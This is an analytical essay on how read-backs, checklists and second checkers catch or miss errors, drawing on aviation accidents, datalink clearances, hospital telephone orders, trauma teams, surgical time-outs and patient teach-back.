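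Airlines with good safety records use similar drills. The NTSB cites a Boeing magazine article for which a small group of operators, most of them safer than average, described their methods. One required pilots to touch each control they would use to abandon a take-off, and the group enforced word-for-word responses. The article doesn't compare these operators with less safe airlines, which may have used the same drills. Fixed wording makes a missing answer easier to notice, but it also makes it easier to answer out of habit.

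Shortening the list leaves more time for each item. According to Flight Safety Foundation (1991), an engineering approach would check everything needed to configure the aircraft, while a human-performance approach would fit the list to what people can reliably do. Dismukes and Berman also found a practical reason to shorten one checklist. It repeated nearly every item in the flow, which may have encouraged pilots to skip the flow and do everything from the list.

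Their other advice has the opposite effect, because requiring a separate answer for each component makes a list longer. An airline could follow both pieces of advice by removing minor items and asking more precise questions about the rest, which would always include the flaps.

### Electronic checklists and take-off warnings

An electronic checklist that senses a control's position can compare it with the required setting. Unlike a colleague listening to "fifteen, fifteen, green light", it doesn't rely on the pilot's answer. Dismukes and Berman expect such checklists to reduce some of the deviations they saw, but warn that pilots may come to depend on them.

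Dismukes and Berman observed pilots depending on an automatic chime. The monitoring pilot had to announce when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before the chime sounded. Pilots omitted the call or waited for the chime on about 140 occasions, by their estimate around a third of the time. The chime usually made the call unnecessary, but the call was meant to protect against cases where someone had set the automatic system incorrectly and the chime might not sound.

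Take-off warnings also compare the actual flap position with the required one. On the Delta aircraft, a horn should have sounded when the captain pushed the throttles forward with the flaps up. The NTSB found a faulty switch in the system. Three weeks earlier, an inspection had found the warning weak and intermittent, and mechanics had replaced the horn, possibly without ever finding the real fault.

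After the Detroit accident, in which the take-off warning had also failed, the FAA issued a bulletin telling its inspectors to review how airlines tested these systems. It reached the office responsible for Delta on 30 August 1988, the day before the Dallas crash. A survey of 1,190 Boeing 727s after the crash found 35 faults in their warning systems. Even if every fault would have silenced the horn, the horn would have worked on about 97 percent of the aircraft.

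The Spanair warning failed too, and investigators could not reliably establish why, according to the Aviation Safety Network. When a warning does work, the crew abandons the take-off and there is usually no accident to investigate, so these accidents don't show that the warnings seldom work. Dismukes and Berman mention numerous reports of pilots abandoning a take-off after a warning.

A take-off warning can back up a checklist answered by rote, but if testing the warning is itself a checklist item, a crew can skip that or answer it by rote too. In 2007, an MD-83 carrying 140 passengers took off from Lanzarote without its flaps set for take-off. CIAIAC's *Report IN 022 2007* (2022) notes that the crew had not tested the take-off warning before starting the engines, although their cockpit preparation checklist required it.

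### When a second checker adds something

Two people catch more errors than one only if they don't tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each of two pilots would overlook a wrong flap setting 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often both would miss it under different assumptions.

| Invented case | Wrong settings that both miss, per 100 |
|---|---|
| The second pilot always looks, and the two miss errors independently | 1 |
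| Both look, but each misses 5% on normal flights and 55% on the one flight in ten when they are rushed | 3.25 |
| The second pilot relies on the first pilot's answer half the time | 5.5 |
| The second pilot always relies on the first pilot's answer | 10 |

Two rushed pilots do worse together than two independent ones, even though neither copies the other and each still misses 10 percent overall, because their misses tend to happen on the same flights. On Delta 1141, the crew were rushed and the second officer probably relied on the first officer's words, so having three people in the cockpit added very little protection.

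In *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (2018), Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues tested this kind of dependence at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Students searched 12 screens of 160 Japanese characters for four target characters and clicked on each one they found. Some students searched only once. In the other groups, either the same student or a different one searched again, with the first set of marks either still visible in red or removed. The analysis included 183 students.

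People missed fewer characters with every form of double check than with a single check. Two people did better than one person searching twice when the marks stayed visible, but only about as well when the marks disappeared.

Students who could see their own earlier marks also finished their second search faster than the single-check group finished its only one. Masuda and colleagues suspect that seeing the marks made the students more confident. They could not tell whether the students tried less hard or the red marks drew their attention away from the characters they had missed.

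A pilot who checks his own flow is in a similar position, because he remembers what he set and the panel looks as he left it. The experiment suggests that he should start again from the instruments as if he had set nothing, which is difficult because he can't forget what he set. The case for hiding the first result is weaker when two people check, because Masuda and colleagues report a significant benefit from hiding the marks only when the same person searched twice. Their participants were also students looking for characters on a screen, which is very different from two pilots preparing for take-off.

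Hiding the marks also adds work, because someone has to combine the two sets of results. In the experiment, the software did this automatically. In a cockpit, both pilots could read the flap indicator before either spoke, then compare their readings, but this would take longer than the usual exchange. An airline might reserve it for a few settings that could cause a crash if set wrongly.

Adding people to the same check can make it worse. Masuda and colleagues cite an experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka in which people checked addresses on envelopes. Groups of three or more found a smaller share of the errors than groups of two. In a separate sorting task where each person checked something different, larger groups did better. Having one pilot check the flap indicator and another the lever would follow the same principle and make clear who is responsible for each check.

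The second checker must then be willing to speak up. In the cockpit observations, monitoring captains corrected 27.9 percent of the flying first officers' deviations, but monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1 percent of the flying captains' deviations. Dismukes and Berman could not tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or were more reluctant to mention them. A planted-error test, like those researchers have used with surgical teams, could help separate these explanations if the experimenters also asked the silent first officers what they had seen.

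## Datalink: replacing the spoken read-back with a button

Controllers can also send clearances as text through datalink, formally controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC). The pilot answers by pressing a button instead of repeating the clearance. In some airspace the aircraft also transmits the altitude or route that the pilots have entered, which partly replaces the read-back.

### From the message to the flight computer

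Suppose a controller sends "CLIMB TO REACH FL390 BY 1325", meaning that the aircraft must be at about 39,000 feet no later than 13:25. The pilots read the message on a cockpit display and select WILCO ("will comply") to accept the clearance, UNABLE to refuse it, or STANDBY to ask for time, after which they must still accept or refuse. If they accept, they then set the new altitude on the autopilot panel, as they would after a spoken clearance.

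A new route takes more steps. Pressing LOAD copies it into the flight computer, where the pilots compare it with the message, and pressing EXECUTE makes it the active route. A passage in ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a bulletin on errors over the North Atlantic, puts WILCO between LOAD and EXECUTE. NAV CANADA's *AIP Canada Supplement 065/2026* (2026), which sets out the procedure for Canadian airspace, tells crews to press WILCO only after EXECUTE. The controller sees the same word whether the crew is promising to make the route active, as in the ICAO passage, or reporting that it has done so, as in the Canadian procedure.

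### Errors that text removes

*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio recordings from June 2016, before the Kansas City en route centre had datalink. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read nine of them back wrongly. Eight of the errors were in radio frequencies and one was in an altitude. Frequency changes made up half of the instructions, so pilots made about 1.4 errors per 100 frequency changes and 0.2 per 100 other instructions.

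Text works well for frequencies because a pilot can't mishear a written number and can reread it instead of having to remember it. Some aircraft load the new frequency into the radio, which prevents misdialling, although the pilot can still forget to switch to it. Datalink also delivers each message to a single aircraft, so a crew with a similar call sign can't accept it by mistake. The controller can still choose the wrong aircraft or send the wrong frequency.

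Lennertz and colleagues describe datalink as immune to read-back and hearback errors, which is true because pilots don't read the clearance back. But a pilot who misreads a clearance sends the same WILCO as one who reads it correctly. In the earlier model, s falls to zero, so text has to lower e enough to compensate. In Kansas City, controllers corrected seven of the nine wrong read-backs, which left about 0.17 errors per 100 instructions. To match that without any corrections, text would have to prevent 78 percent of the original errors. That seems achievable for frequencies, but less so for clearances that are hard to interpret. The baseline alone can't show datalink's effect, and the researchers planned to repeat the analysis about a year after datalink arrived.

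Other crews lose information too, because with datalink they don't hear the clearances and read-backs they would hear on the radio, from which they might notice that another aircraft is heading for their altitude. A controller also can't stress a word in a text message, as he might stress "at 12:05" when speaking.

### Climbing too early

A conditional clearance ties an action to a time or place. "At 12:05, climb" means the crew must not start before 12:05, whereas "climb to reach 39,000 feet by 12:15" lets them start immediately. In an example from ICAO, a controller messages a crew at 11:33 to stay at 37,000 feet, climb at 12:05, and reach 39,000 feet by 12:15. The crew answers WILCO, and a minute later an automatic report shows the aircraft is already climbing.

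The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a case in which this brought two aircraft too close together. At about 20:10, a Boeing 747 crew received a clearance to climb to 35,000 feet at 20:18. The controller had chosen the later time to keep the 747 fifteen minutes from a Boeing 737 on a crossing route at that altitude. The 747 crew climbed immediately and reported level at 20:12.

*The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, by Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019), traces such errors partly to what pilots are used to seeing. In 2017, New York's oceanic controllers sent about 50,700 messages telling pilots to reach an altitude "by" a certain time, but only about 1,300 telling them to climb "at" a certain time. When a message contains both instructions, pilots may notice only the familiar one. One pilot reported that both crew members had read and verified a clearance,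 but that the "at" part "did not register in our brains". Another crew, who had been asking for a higher altitude for a while, saw the climb they were hoping for but missed the time.

The researchers examined reports of altitude deviations from two overlapping areas:

| Deviations attributed to pilots | North Atlantic, 2017 | New York oceanic area, January 2014 to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 46 | 35 |
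| Known to involve datalink | 26 | 22 |
| Involved a conditional clearance | 9 | 23 |
| Crew climbed early | 6 | 15 |
| Crew climbed early after "at" and "by" in one message | 1 | 12 |

At least 14 of the 15 early climbs in the New York area followed datalink messages. The reports don't show that datalink is more dangerous than radio, because the number of clearances that controllers gave by voice is unknown. The same omission can happen in speech. In one of the New York cases, a radio operator relayed only the "by" part of a clearance, without the "at" part, and the aircraft climbed four minutes early.

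From the 2017 data, Lennertz and colleagues would expect one large altitude deviation for every 600 messages that combine "at" and "by". That is about 0.17 per 100 messages, the same as the rate of uncorrected read-back errors in Kansas City, although the deviation estimate is based on very few events. Most uncorrected read-back errors have no consequences, but each of these deviations put an aircraft at an altitude where the controller did not expect it.

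One remedy is to begin the message with an instruction to maintain the present altitude. New York's controllers did this in about 95 percent of the combined messages, but the instruction also seems to have been in the message in 11 of the 15 cases where crews climbed early. The instruction may help, but crews can miss it.

Another safeguard is for both pilots to read the message silently before either presses WILCO. If one pilot reads a climb clearance aloud and skips "at", the other hears a plausible clearance and has no chance to catch the error. A review of training material from seven airlines found that one specified silent reading, two recommended reading aloud and four gave no procedure. Even with silent reading, both pilots may miss "at" if they are expecting the climb.

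If one pilot presses WILCO before the other has read the message, the other's check comes too late to affect the reply. Long messages add another risk because some displays let crews accept a clearance from its first page, while others require them to reach the last page first. In one of the New York early climbs, the pilot reported seeing only the second page. The deviation reports don't show how often crews press WILCO too soon.

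In *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, Cardosi and Lennertz (2022) reviewed more than 4,000 US occurrence reports and found that conditional clearances were again the most common source of datalink errors. Some crews also mistook a question for a clearance. In two of the 2017 deviations, a controller asked when the crew could accept a higher altitude, and the crew replied that it could now or at any time, then climbed.

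Pilots can mistake the absence of a reply for approval. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), written for users of the US datalink system, warns about a reminder that some Airbus displays show seven and a half minutes after an unanswered request. The display alternates between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". Some pilots have taken this for a clearance and changed course or altitude.

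Some aircraft can now warn a crew that acts too early on a conditional clearance it has accepted. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the flight computer displays a warning if, for example, the selected altitude changes by more than 150 feet before the condition is met.

### Routes that crews misread or load incorrectly

Partial reroutes cause a different kind of misunderstanding. A message such as "cleared to" a point "via route clearance" contains a new route to that point, but some crews have read it as permission to fly there directly, according to AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023). Crews may also have to re-enter their departure procedure, the published route away from the airport. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, reports that the FAA recorded 20 deviations at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey in 2022 after crews didn't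 re-enter it.

The LOAD button does not always load the whole clearance. L3Harris warns that when a message changes only the arrival procedure, some aircraft display LOAD but do not load the change when the pilot presses it. Some flight computers also select the wrong location when two waypoints share a name.

A pilot's report in ASRS's *CENAMER CPDLC Load Concerns* (2026) describes such an error going unnoticed until a fuel warning. The crew loaded and executed a reroute from Central American controllers, and the aircraft kept flying in roughly the same direction. When the warning made them inspect the route, they found that the new point was nowhere near their destination. They later deleted the waypoint LIB and entered it again, and the computer offered three sets of coordinates. A spoken read-back of "LIB" would have sounded correct whichever set the computer was using.

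Problems with loading routes contributed to a temporary return to voice in Canada. Gander, the centre that controls the western side of the North Atlantic, began sending more route changes by datalink in December 2024. In May 2025, controllers went back to giving route changes by voice before aircraft reached the ocean. NAV CANADA's *AIP Canada Supplement 052/2026* (2026) attributes this to controllers' workload and pilots' confusion. Datalink reroutes resumed in July 2026, after system changes that connect each new route to the original flight plan.

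The monitoring agency counted 475 errors in aircraft's lateral position across the North Atlantic in 2025, 71 percent more than in 2024, according to OPSGROUP. Datalink does not account for the whole increase, because the total includes errors from other causes and other control centres, and Gander gave these pre-ocean changes by voice for most of the year.

### Checking what the pilots entered

About five minutes after a crew answers WILCO to a new route, Gander sends the message "CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE". The pilots press a button to reply, and the aircraft transmits the active route from its flight computer. The ground system compares this with the route the controller issued and alerts the controller if they differ.

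A January 2026 FAA notice, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, describes crews who replied WILCO before loading the new route. Their aircraft transmitted the old route and set off alerts. These alerts distract controllers, but they also show that a crew has accepted a route its aircraft is not yet set to fly, which controllers could not tell from the WILCO reply alone.

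The check works only if the reply comes from the flight computer. ICAO tells crews not to type the route as free text, because the ground system can't compare free text automatically. A typed reply could also come from memory, like "Rozo" in the Cali example. To guard against expectation bias, ICAO advises crews to read the route in the flight computer before comparing it with their written record.

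Radar systems in London have used a similar check for altitudes since December 2005. Aircraft transmit the altitude the pilots have selected on the autopilot panel, and the controller sees it beside the actual altitude. *Mode S* (Edmunds, 2010) describes a crew that was cleared to descend to 13,000 feet but selected 11,000. The controller noticed the selected altitude and queried it before the aircraft went too low.

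The display also helps when a pilot reads back an instruction correctly but then does the wrong thing, which in 2008 was by far the most common factor when aircraft missed their assigned altitudes in UK airspace. According to Edmunds, who worked for the UK air traffic service NATS, the display's introduction was followed by a 63 percent fall in severity-weighted risk from three kinds of error it was meant to prevent. The display probably helped, but this was a before-and-after comparison and NATS was running an awareness campaign in the same period, so the display's share of the improvement is uncertain.

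When a UK controller sees that a pilot has selected the wrong altitude, the procedure is to say "check selected level" and repeat the correct altitude without mentioning the wrong one. The pilot then has to look at the panel. Leaving out the wrong number presumably also prevents anyone from mistaking it for a new clearance.

London's controllers originally had to notice for themselves when the altitude a pilot had selected differed from the cleared one. *Downlink of Pilot Selected Levels*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, describes systems that compare the two automatically. Pilots must still confirm every altitude by voice or datalink. They need time to set the panel, and they sometimes have good reason to select a different altitude, for example when the flight computer is managing several restrictions during a descent.

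| Error | Spoken read-back | WILCO | Altitude selected in the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot mishears or misreads the altitude | Can reveal it | Cannot | Can reveal it |
| The pilot understands the altitude but selects another | Cannot | Cannot | Can reveal it |
| The pilot selects the right altitude but the aircraft doesn't follow it | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| The controller gives an altitude by mistake | Only if the controller compares it with what he intended | Cannot | Only if the controller compares it with what he intended |

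A read-back is evidence of what the pilot heard, and the selected altitude is evidence of what the pilot has set the autopilot to do, but neither guarantees what the aircraft will do next. ICAO's *The Problem of Low Efficiency of Vertical Intent Flag in DAPs* describes a flight in December 2019 that was cleared to descend from 8,400 to 8,100 metres. The pilot selected 8,100 correctly but set a rate of climb instead of descent, so the aircraft went up. The selected and cleared altitudes matched, and the system gave no advance warning. NATS also found 35 cases in London in which the autopilot failed to level off at the selected altitude.

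ICAO's *Analysis of False SFL Mismatch Alarm in ATM Automation System* reports that faulty radar data in Chengdu, China, set off alarms about altitude changes that neither the controller nor the crew had made.

An automatic comparison of settings, like software that checks read-backs, can't detect a mistaken clearance. AeroInside's *United B772 and Fedex B772 over Atlantic on Jun 21st 2025* (2025) reports that an oceanic controller sent a United Airlines crew a new route and inadvertently included a change to 36,000 feet. A FedEx freighter was flying the opposite way at 35,000 feet, and the two aircraft came too close.

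A controller in London gave a climb and a turn to the wrong aircraft, which had a similar call sign. He recognised his mistake when he saw that aircraft's selected altitude change to 17,000 feet on his display, and he kept the traffic safely apart.

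## Read-back of orders and results in hospitals

A nurse who takes an order by telephone writes it down before she repeats it. She then reads out the text that the pharmacist and the next nurse will act on, so her read-back checks both what she heard and what she wrote. Similarly, a route sent from the flight computer shows what the crew has entered.

### Writing the order down first

Suppose a doctor phones a ward and orders 15 milligrams of a drug, and the nurse writes "50 mg". If she repeats the order from memory, she says "fifteen", the doctor agrees, and the chart still has 50. If she reads from the chart, she says "fifty" and the doctor can correct her. Also saying the digits, "five zero", makes the two numbers easier to tell apart over a bad line. The exchange is complete only when the doctor has confirmed what the nurse read back.

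Valley Health (2019), an American health system, teaches staff that a read-back differs from a repeat-back only in that the listener writes the message down and reads it out from the note. Its example of a repeat-back is a designer who is asked for 750 copies of a newsletter by Monday evening and repeats the number and the deadline. In a read-back, the designer would write down the request and read out the note.

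A nurse who writes an order down first may still glance at the chart and say the dose she remembers instead of reading what she wrote, as a pilot may say "Rozo" while the display shows "Romeo". She can also read back her own handwriting when nobody else could read it.

A read-back checks only the details the listener repeats. Patient Safety Solutions' *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020) relays a case from ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation, in which a miscommunicated telephone order for the painkiller hydromorphone led to an oral liquid being dispensed instead of the injectable form. A home care nurse injected the liquid, which harmed the patient. A read-back of only the drug and dose would leave the form unchecked. ISMP Canada recommends spelling out the patient's name and giving a second identifier, such as a birth date.

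Even a complete read-back does little to prevent errors of judgment. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn, which staff had taken from a night cabinet after the pharmacy closed. The next day the pharmacy told the nurses that Zosyn was derived from penicillin, and they stopped it, presumably because the patient was allergic. The patient was not harmed. Reading the drug's name back correctly might not have made anyone think of penicillin.

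### The accreditation requirement in the United States

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, added read-back to its national safety goals in the early 2000s. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the person receiving a verbal or telephone order was to write down the complete order or enter it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation from whoever gave it. The goal also covered test results. Some hospitals extended read-back beyond telephone calls, and Today's Hospitalist's *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs* describes how Cincinnati Children's Hospital brought it to the bedside.

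In 2019, Valley Health still told its staff that the Joint Commission required a read-back for every telephone order and every critical laboratory value reported by telephone. The requirement is harder to find in the rules that took effect in January 2026. A webinar on the new manual, the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), lists three requirements on verbal orders for hospitals:

- The hospital minimises verbal medication orders.
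- Only authorised staff accept and record verbal orders.
- The practitioner responsible dates, times and authenticates every order.

Read-back appears in none of them. The new goal on critical test results in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) covers who reports a result, to whom and how quickly, but not read-back. On reporting results, the short version of the Joint Commission's *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals* (2026) likewise covers only getting important ones to the right person on time.

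The Joint Commission may still expect read-back despite the shorter wording. The Joint Commission (2025) eliminated 48 percent of the hospital requirements tied to federal regulations, but it moved the detail behind some of them into its surveyors' guide and told hospitals that its expectations for compliance had not changed. Surveyors could still ask about read-back at a hospital that abandoned it because of the shorter wording.

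Minimising verbal orders may prevent more errors than checking them, since nobody can mishear a typed order. Doctors can still type an order into the wrong patient's record, so some hospital software makes them re-enter the patient's details.

### Laboratory results by telephone

Laboratories phone a ward when a test result is dangerous enough to need immediate action. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) looked to aviation for a way to reduce misunderstandings in these calls.

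The number of errors that read-backs catch is hard to interpret as a measure of their benefit without a comparison group. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 calls and its staff correct 30 wrong read-backs. In the earlier model, those 30 are 1,000 × e × s × h. They could be all the errors that occurred, or there could have been another 30 that nobody caught. The count also can't show how many of the 30 would have reached a patient without read-back, because a nurse might have noticed that the value was implausible or looked up the result on the computer before acting.

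A fairer test would randomly assign calls to end with or without a read-back, then compare the value written on the ward with the value in the laboratory's system. Someone would have to make that comparison within minutes, so that no patient was treated on a wrong number. The test would also capture any effect on attention, because a nurse who knows she will have to read the value back may listen more carefully.

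Hospitals more often measure whether staff follow the rule. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes a health system that measured this by reviewing its telephoned critical results by hand. It was also considering software that would prevent technicians from verifying a result until they entered the comment "verified by read back". That would push recorded compliance close to 100 percent, but entering the comment is no more demanding than clicking "OK".

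### Trauma and resuscitation teams

In an emergency, staff speak orders aloud and often write them down only afterwards, so the listener has to repeat them without a written text to read from. In an example from *Tool*, by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), one team member calls out that the patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48. A second repeats both readings, and the first says "Correct".

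*The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, an observational study of trauma teams, reports that these teams usually have 7 to 12 members and are often assembled for the occasion. In a group that large, if an order is not addressed to anyone in particular, each member may assume that someone else will carry it out. Repeating the order therefore shows who has taken on the task as well as what they heard.

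How often teams read back orders varies widely. For *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (Ryan, Williams and colleagues, 2025), an observer stood within five feet of the team's lead doctor at a Milwaukee trauma centre and recorded 186 orders between February 2020 and December 2021. Someone repeated 73.5 percent of the drug orders aloud and 61.9 percent of the orders for blood. An earlier study of children's trauma care by El-Shafy and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found a closed loop for only 26 percent of orders.

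Ryan and colleagues counted an order as closed-loop if someone repeated it, whether or not the doctor then confirmed the repetition, so the full loop may have been less common than they reported.

The orders themselves left out much of what a nurse would need to know:

| Included in the order | Drug orders |
|---|---|
| Name of the drug | 73.6% |
| Dose | 62.0% |
| Route, such as into a vein or a muscle | 17.8% |
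| All three | 14.1% |

For 100 drug orders, the observer also noted whether a unit was given, and only four orders included one. None of the 21 orders for blood gave both the product and the blood type, and 11 gave neither, as in "Hang a unit of blood."

None of the blood orders were complete, including the 13 that staff repeated. Staff also repeated 111 drug orders, but only 23 of all the drug orders were complete, so at least 88 of the repeated ones were incomplete. A nurse who repeats "a unit of blood" has heard the doctor correctly, so the doctor has no reason to object. The repetition could expose the gap only if she had to supply the missing part, for example by asking "O negative?". The study followed an incident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete order. Such a transfusion can endanger a later pregnancy.

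Some of the omissions are less serious than they look in the table. People in the room can often assume that a drug goes into a vein, and if an order doesn't have to state the route, 57.7 percent of the drug orders were complete. Urgency doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because completeness was nearly the same for the most severely injured patients (13.7 percent) as for the others (14.7 percent). Experience doesn't obviously help either, since none of the ten drug orders from supervising physicians was complete, though ten orders are too few to conclude much.

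Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that closed-loop communication reduces errors and speeds up tasks, but they did not measure whether repeated orders led to fewer errors. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, a review of teamwork in emergency and operating rooms, more cautiously describes an association with faster and more efficient tasks. That association could arise even if repetition has no effect, because simple orders are easier to repeat and quicker to carry out, and a calm, practised team may be better at both than a struggling one.

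In a simulation, researchers can control the patient's condition, which observers in a trauma bay can't. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, report that read-back helped information get across in staged emergencies. That is a necessary step towards preventing an error, but a team can share a fact and still act on it wrongly. The result supports a causal claim only to the extent that the researchers, not the participants, decided which facts to read back, because a participant who chooses to repeat something may already have been paying more attention to it.

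The randomised pilot study *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* blindfolded team leaders in veterinary training to get teams to speak. A leader who can't see has to rely on what the others say and can't take a nod as an answer. The study mainly measured how often teams used closed-loop communication, so even a large effect could show that blindfolding helps teach the habit but wouldn't show that the habit saves patients.

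### Errors planted in the surgical time-out

Before the first incision, a surgical team stops for a spoken check called the time-out. Under the Joint Commission's 2026 goals, the team must agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure, and the hospital must document that the team completed the time-out. A signed form shows that the team said the words, but not whether anyone would have noticed an error in them.

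Researchers in a German paediatric surgery department tested this with deliberate errors. Over 16 months and 1,800 operations, two senior surgeons made one error in each of 120 randomly chosen time-outs, giving a wrong name, age, sex, allergy, procedure or side. The rest of the team did not know about the study. If nobody had objected by the end of the surgeon's part of the check, the surgeon corrected the error himself, as the ethics committee required.

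The researchers had expected the teams to catch about 95 percent of the errors, but the teams challenged 65 of the 120 errors, or 54 percent. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 45 and 63 percent. The teams went through every item of the time-out in all 120 cases, so they would have scored perfectly on a compliance audit.

This planted-error test can measure the share of errors caught, which an audit or a count of corrections can't do because nobody knows how many errors there were to catch in ordinary work. Here the researchers knew that all 120 time-outs contained an error and that the surgeon had said it aloud. In the earlier model, e and s are therefore both close to 1, and h is the only unknown. The 54 percent is an estimate of h, if we count an error as caught only when someone notices it and speaks up.

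The percentages that the researchers give for each role translate into roughly these numbers:

| Who challenged the error | Errors | Share of all 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologist | 42 | 35% |
| Nurse | 18 | 15% |
| Surgical trainee | 4 | 3% |
| Medical student | 1 | 1% |
| Nobody | 55 | 46% |

The anaesthesiologists may have done better because they have to speak. In this hospital they state the patient's weight and allergies in their own part of the time-out, so they need to have the facts ready, while a trainee only has to listen and agree. But they may also have done better because age, weight and allergies matter more to their work than to most other people's in the room, or because they don't answer to the surgeon. The nurses speak during the time-out too, but the surgeon had corrected the error before their turn came.

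Some silent team members may have noticed the error and kept quiet. A medical student who hears a senior surgeon give the wrong age may think that she misheard, or that it isn't her place to speak up. It is likewise unclear whether first officers who don't correct their captains have noticed the mistake. The researchers didn't ask team members what they had noticed, so we can't tell from the study whether they missed the errors or deferred to the surgeon. Teams did challenge obvious errors more often. They challenged 77 percent of the errors about the child's sex but only 30 percent of those about age, where the surgeon might have called a ten-year-old anything from 5 to 15.

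Real errors could be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. In the study, only the surgeon's words were wrong, while the consent form and the mark on the skin were right. Someone who could see a correct mark might reasonably have dismissed "left" as a slip of the tongue. But real errors are much rarer than one in 15 operations, so teams have even less reason to expect one. The test also covered only one department, whose surgeons led each time-out completely. If a hospital skipped the relevant item one time in ten but otherwise did as well, its teams would catch about 49 percent of such errors.

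The researchers suggest giving everyone in the room, including trainees and students, something to say. This would at least prevent silent agreement, but they haven't tested it, and a trainee can learn to recite a line without thinking as easily as a surgeon can. They also suggest software that would compare what the team says with the patient's record. The software could flag an error that a student might not mention out of deference to the surgeon, but only if the error contradicted the record.

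### Nurses' checks under interruption

A surgical team stops its other work for the time-out, but a nurse giving an injection usually can't. Matsushita and Kobayashi (2013), in *The Impact of Multiple Issues Related to Injection Practice Implementation*, watched 27 Japanese nurses inject painkillers in a simulated ward, first into a muscle and then into a vein. They interrupted only the second run. While the nurse was preparing the drug, the patient rang to ask for it, and when she was ready to inject it, another patient called out that he was about to fall off a portable toilet.

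The researchers scored 14 checks drawn from nursing textbooks and hospital manuals. On average, nurses did 52.7 percent of them in the first run and 40.4 percent in the second.

| Check | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Say the drug's name aloud when taking it from the shelf | 25.9% | 14.8% |
| Point at the drug and the order sheet when checking with a second nurse | 48.1% | 44.4% |
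| Ask the patient to give their full name | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| Check the injection site or trace the drip line | 70.4% | 34.6% |
| Explain the drug's effect and purpose to the patient | 74.1% | 38.5% |

Checks that required speaking the drug's name were rare even without interruptions, although the nurses knew that someone was watching them. Matsushita and Kobayashi note that they credited these checks only if the nurse spoke, so a nurse who read the label silently got no credit. The interruptions clearly reduced only three checks, all at the bedside, where another patient needed urgent help. The nurses were surely right to go to that patient first, but many did not make the missed checks when they returned to the injection.

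The number of incidents, such as a wrong dose or a wrong patient, rose from two to nine. The interruptions may not have caused all of that increase. Seven of the nine were wrong-route errors, and the second run used a different kind of injection, which could have made such errors more likely. One nurse was involved in three of the incidents. Because every nurse did the runs in the same order, fatigue or practice could also have affected the results.

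Asking patients to state their full name takes the least effort of these checks and is one of the least used. Matsushita and Kobayashi point out that patients sometimes answer to someone else's name when a nurse calls it, and that this contributed to a serious accident. A drowsy patient can say "yes" to "Mr Sato?" even if that isn't his name, but he has to say his own name if the nurse asks for it.

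## Teach-back compared with word-for-word repetition

Stating his name confirms a patient's identity but doesn't show whether he understands his treatment. Patients leaving an emergency department often remember and understand little of what staff have told them, according to earlier research cited in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020). Teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in his own words, is meant to find these gaps.

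### One instruction and three replies

Suppose a doctor prescribes a painkiller and tells the patient, "Take one tablet twice a day with food. If your stools turn black, stop taking it and phone us at once, because you may be bleeding inside." She then asks him what he is going to do.

| The patient's reply | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|
| "One tablet twice a day with food. If my stools turn black, stop taking it and phone you at once, because I may be bleeding inside." | He heard the words and can hold them in mind for a few seconds. |
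| "I have one with breakfast and one with dinner. If I see black in the toilet, I don't take any more and I ring you straight away." | He can fit the doses into his day, and he knows what to look for and what to do about it. |
| "I have one with breakfast and one with dinner. If I see black in the toilet, I leave the tablets off until it clears up." | He knows the dose and the warning sign, but he would wait at home while he might be bleeding. |

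The patient who would wait at home could just as easily have repeated the instruction word for word, because he heard "stop taking it" correctly but took it to mean a break of a few days. In the earlier model, s is near zero for this kind of error when people repeat an instruction and much higher when they explain it. Even a correct paraphrase doesn't show that the patient will still remember the warning in two weeks.

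Finding the misunderstanding is only half of the method. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines it as a loop:

1. The educator explains something.
2. The patient explains it back, or demonstrates it if it is a skill.
3. The educator clears up any misunderstanding.
4. The educator checks the patient's understanding again.

The last step is easy to leave out. If the doctor says "no, don't wait, ring us" and the patient nods, she still doesn't know whether he has understood. She could instead ask him what he would do if he noticed it on a Saturday night. One correction isn't always enough. The pilot at Kennedy airport read back "13 left" a second time, after the controller had repeated the whole instruction.

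### When the same words mean two things

Repeating an instruction confirms understanding only if the sender and receiver give the words the same meaning, but safety guidance often treats repetition as proof of understanding. RailSafe's *Comms Sense* (2026), an Australian rail bulletin, tells staff to always repeat safety-critical instructions and says that this confirms mutual understanding.

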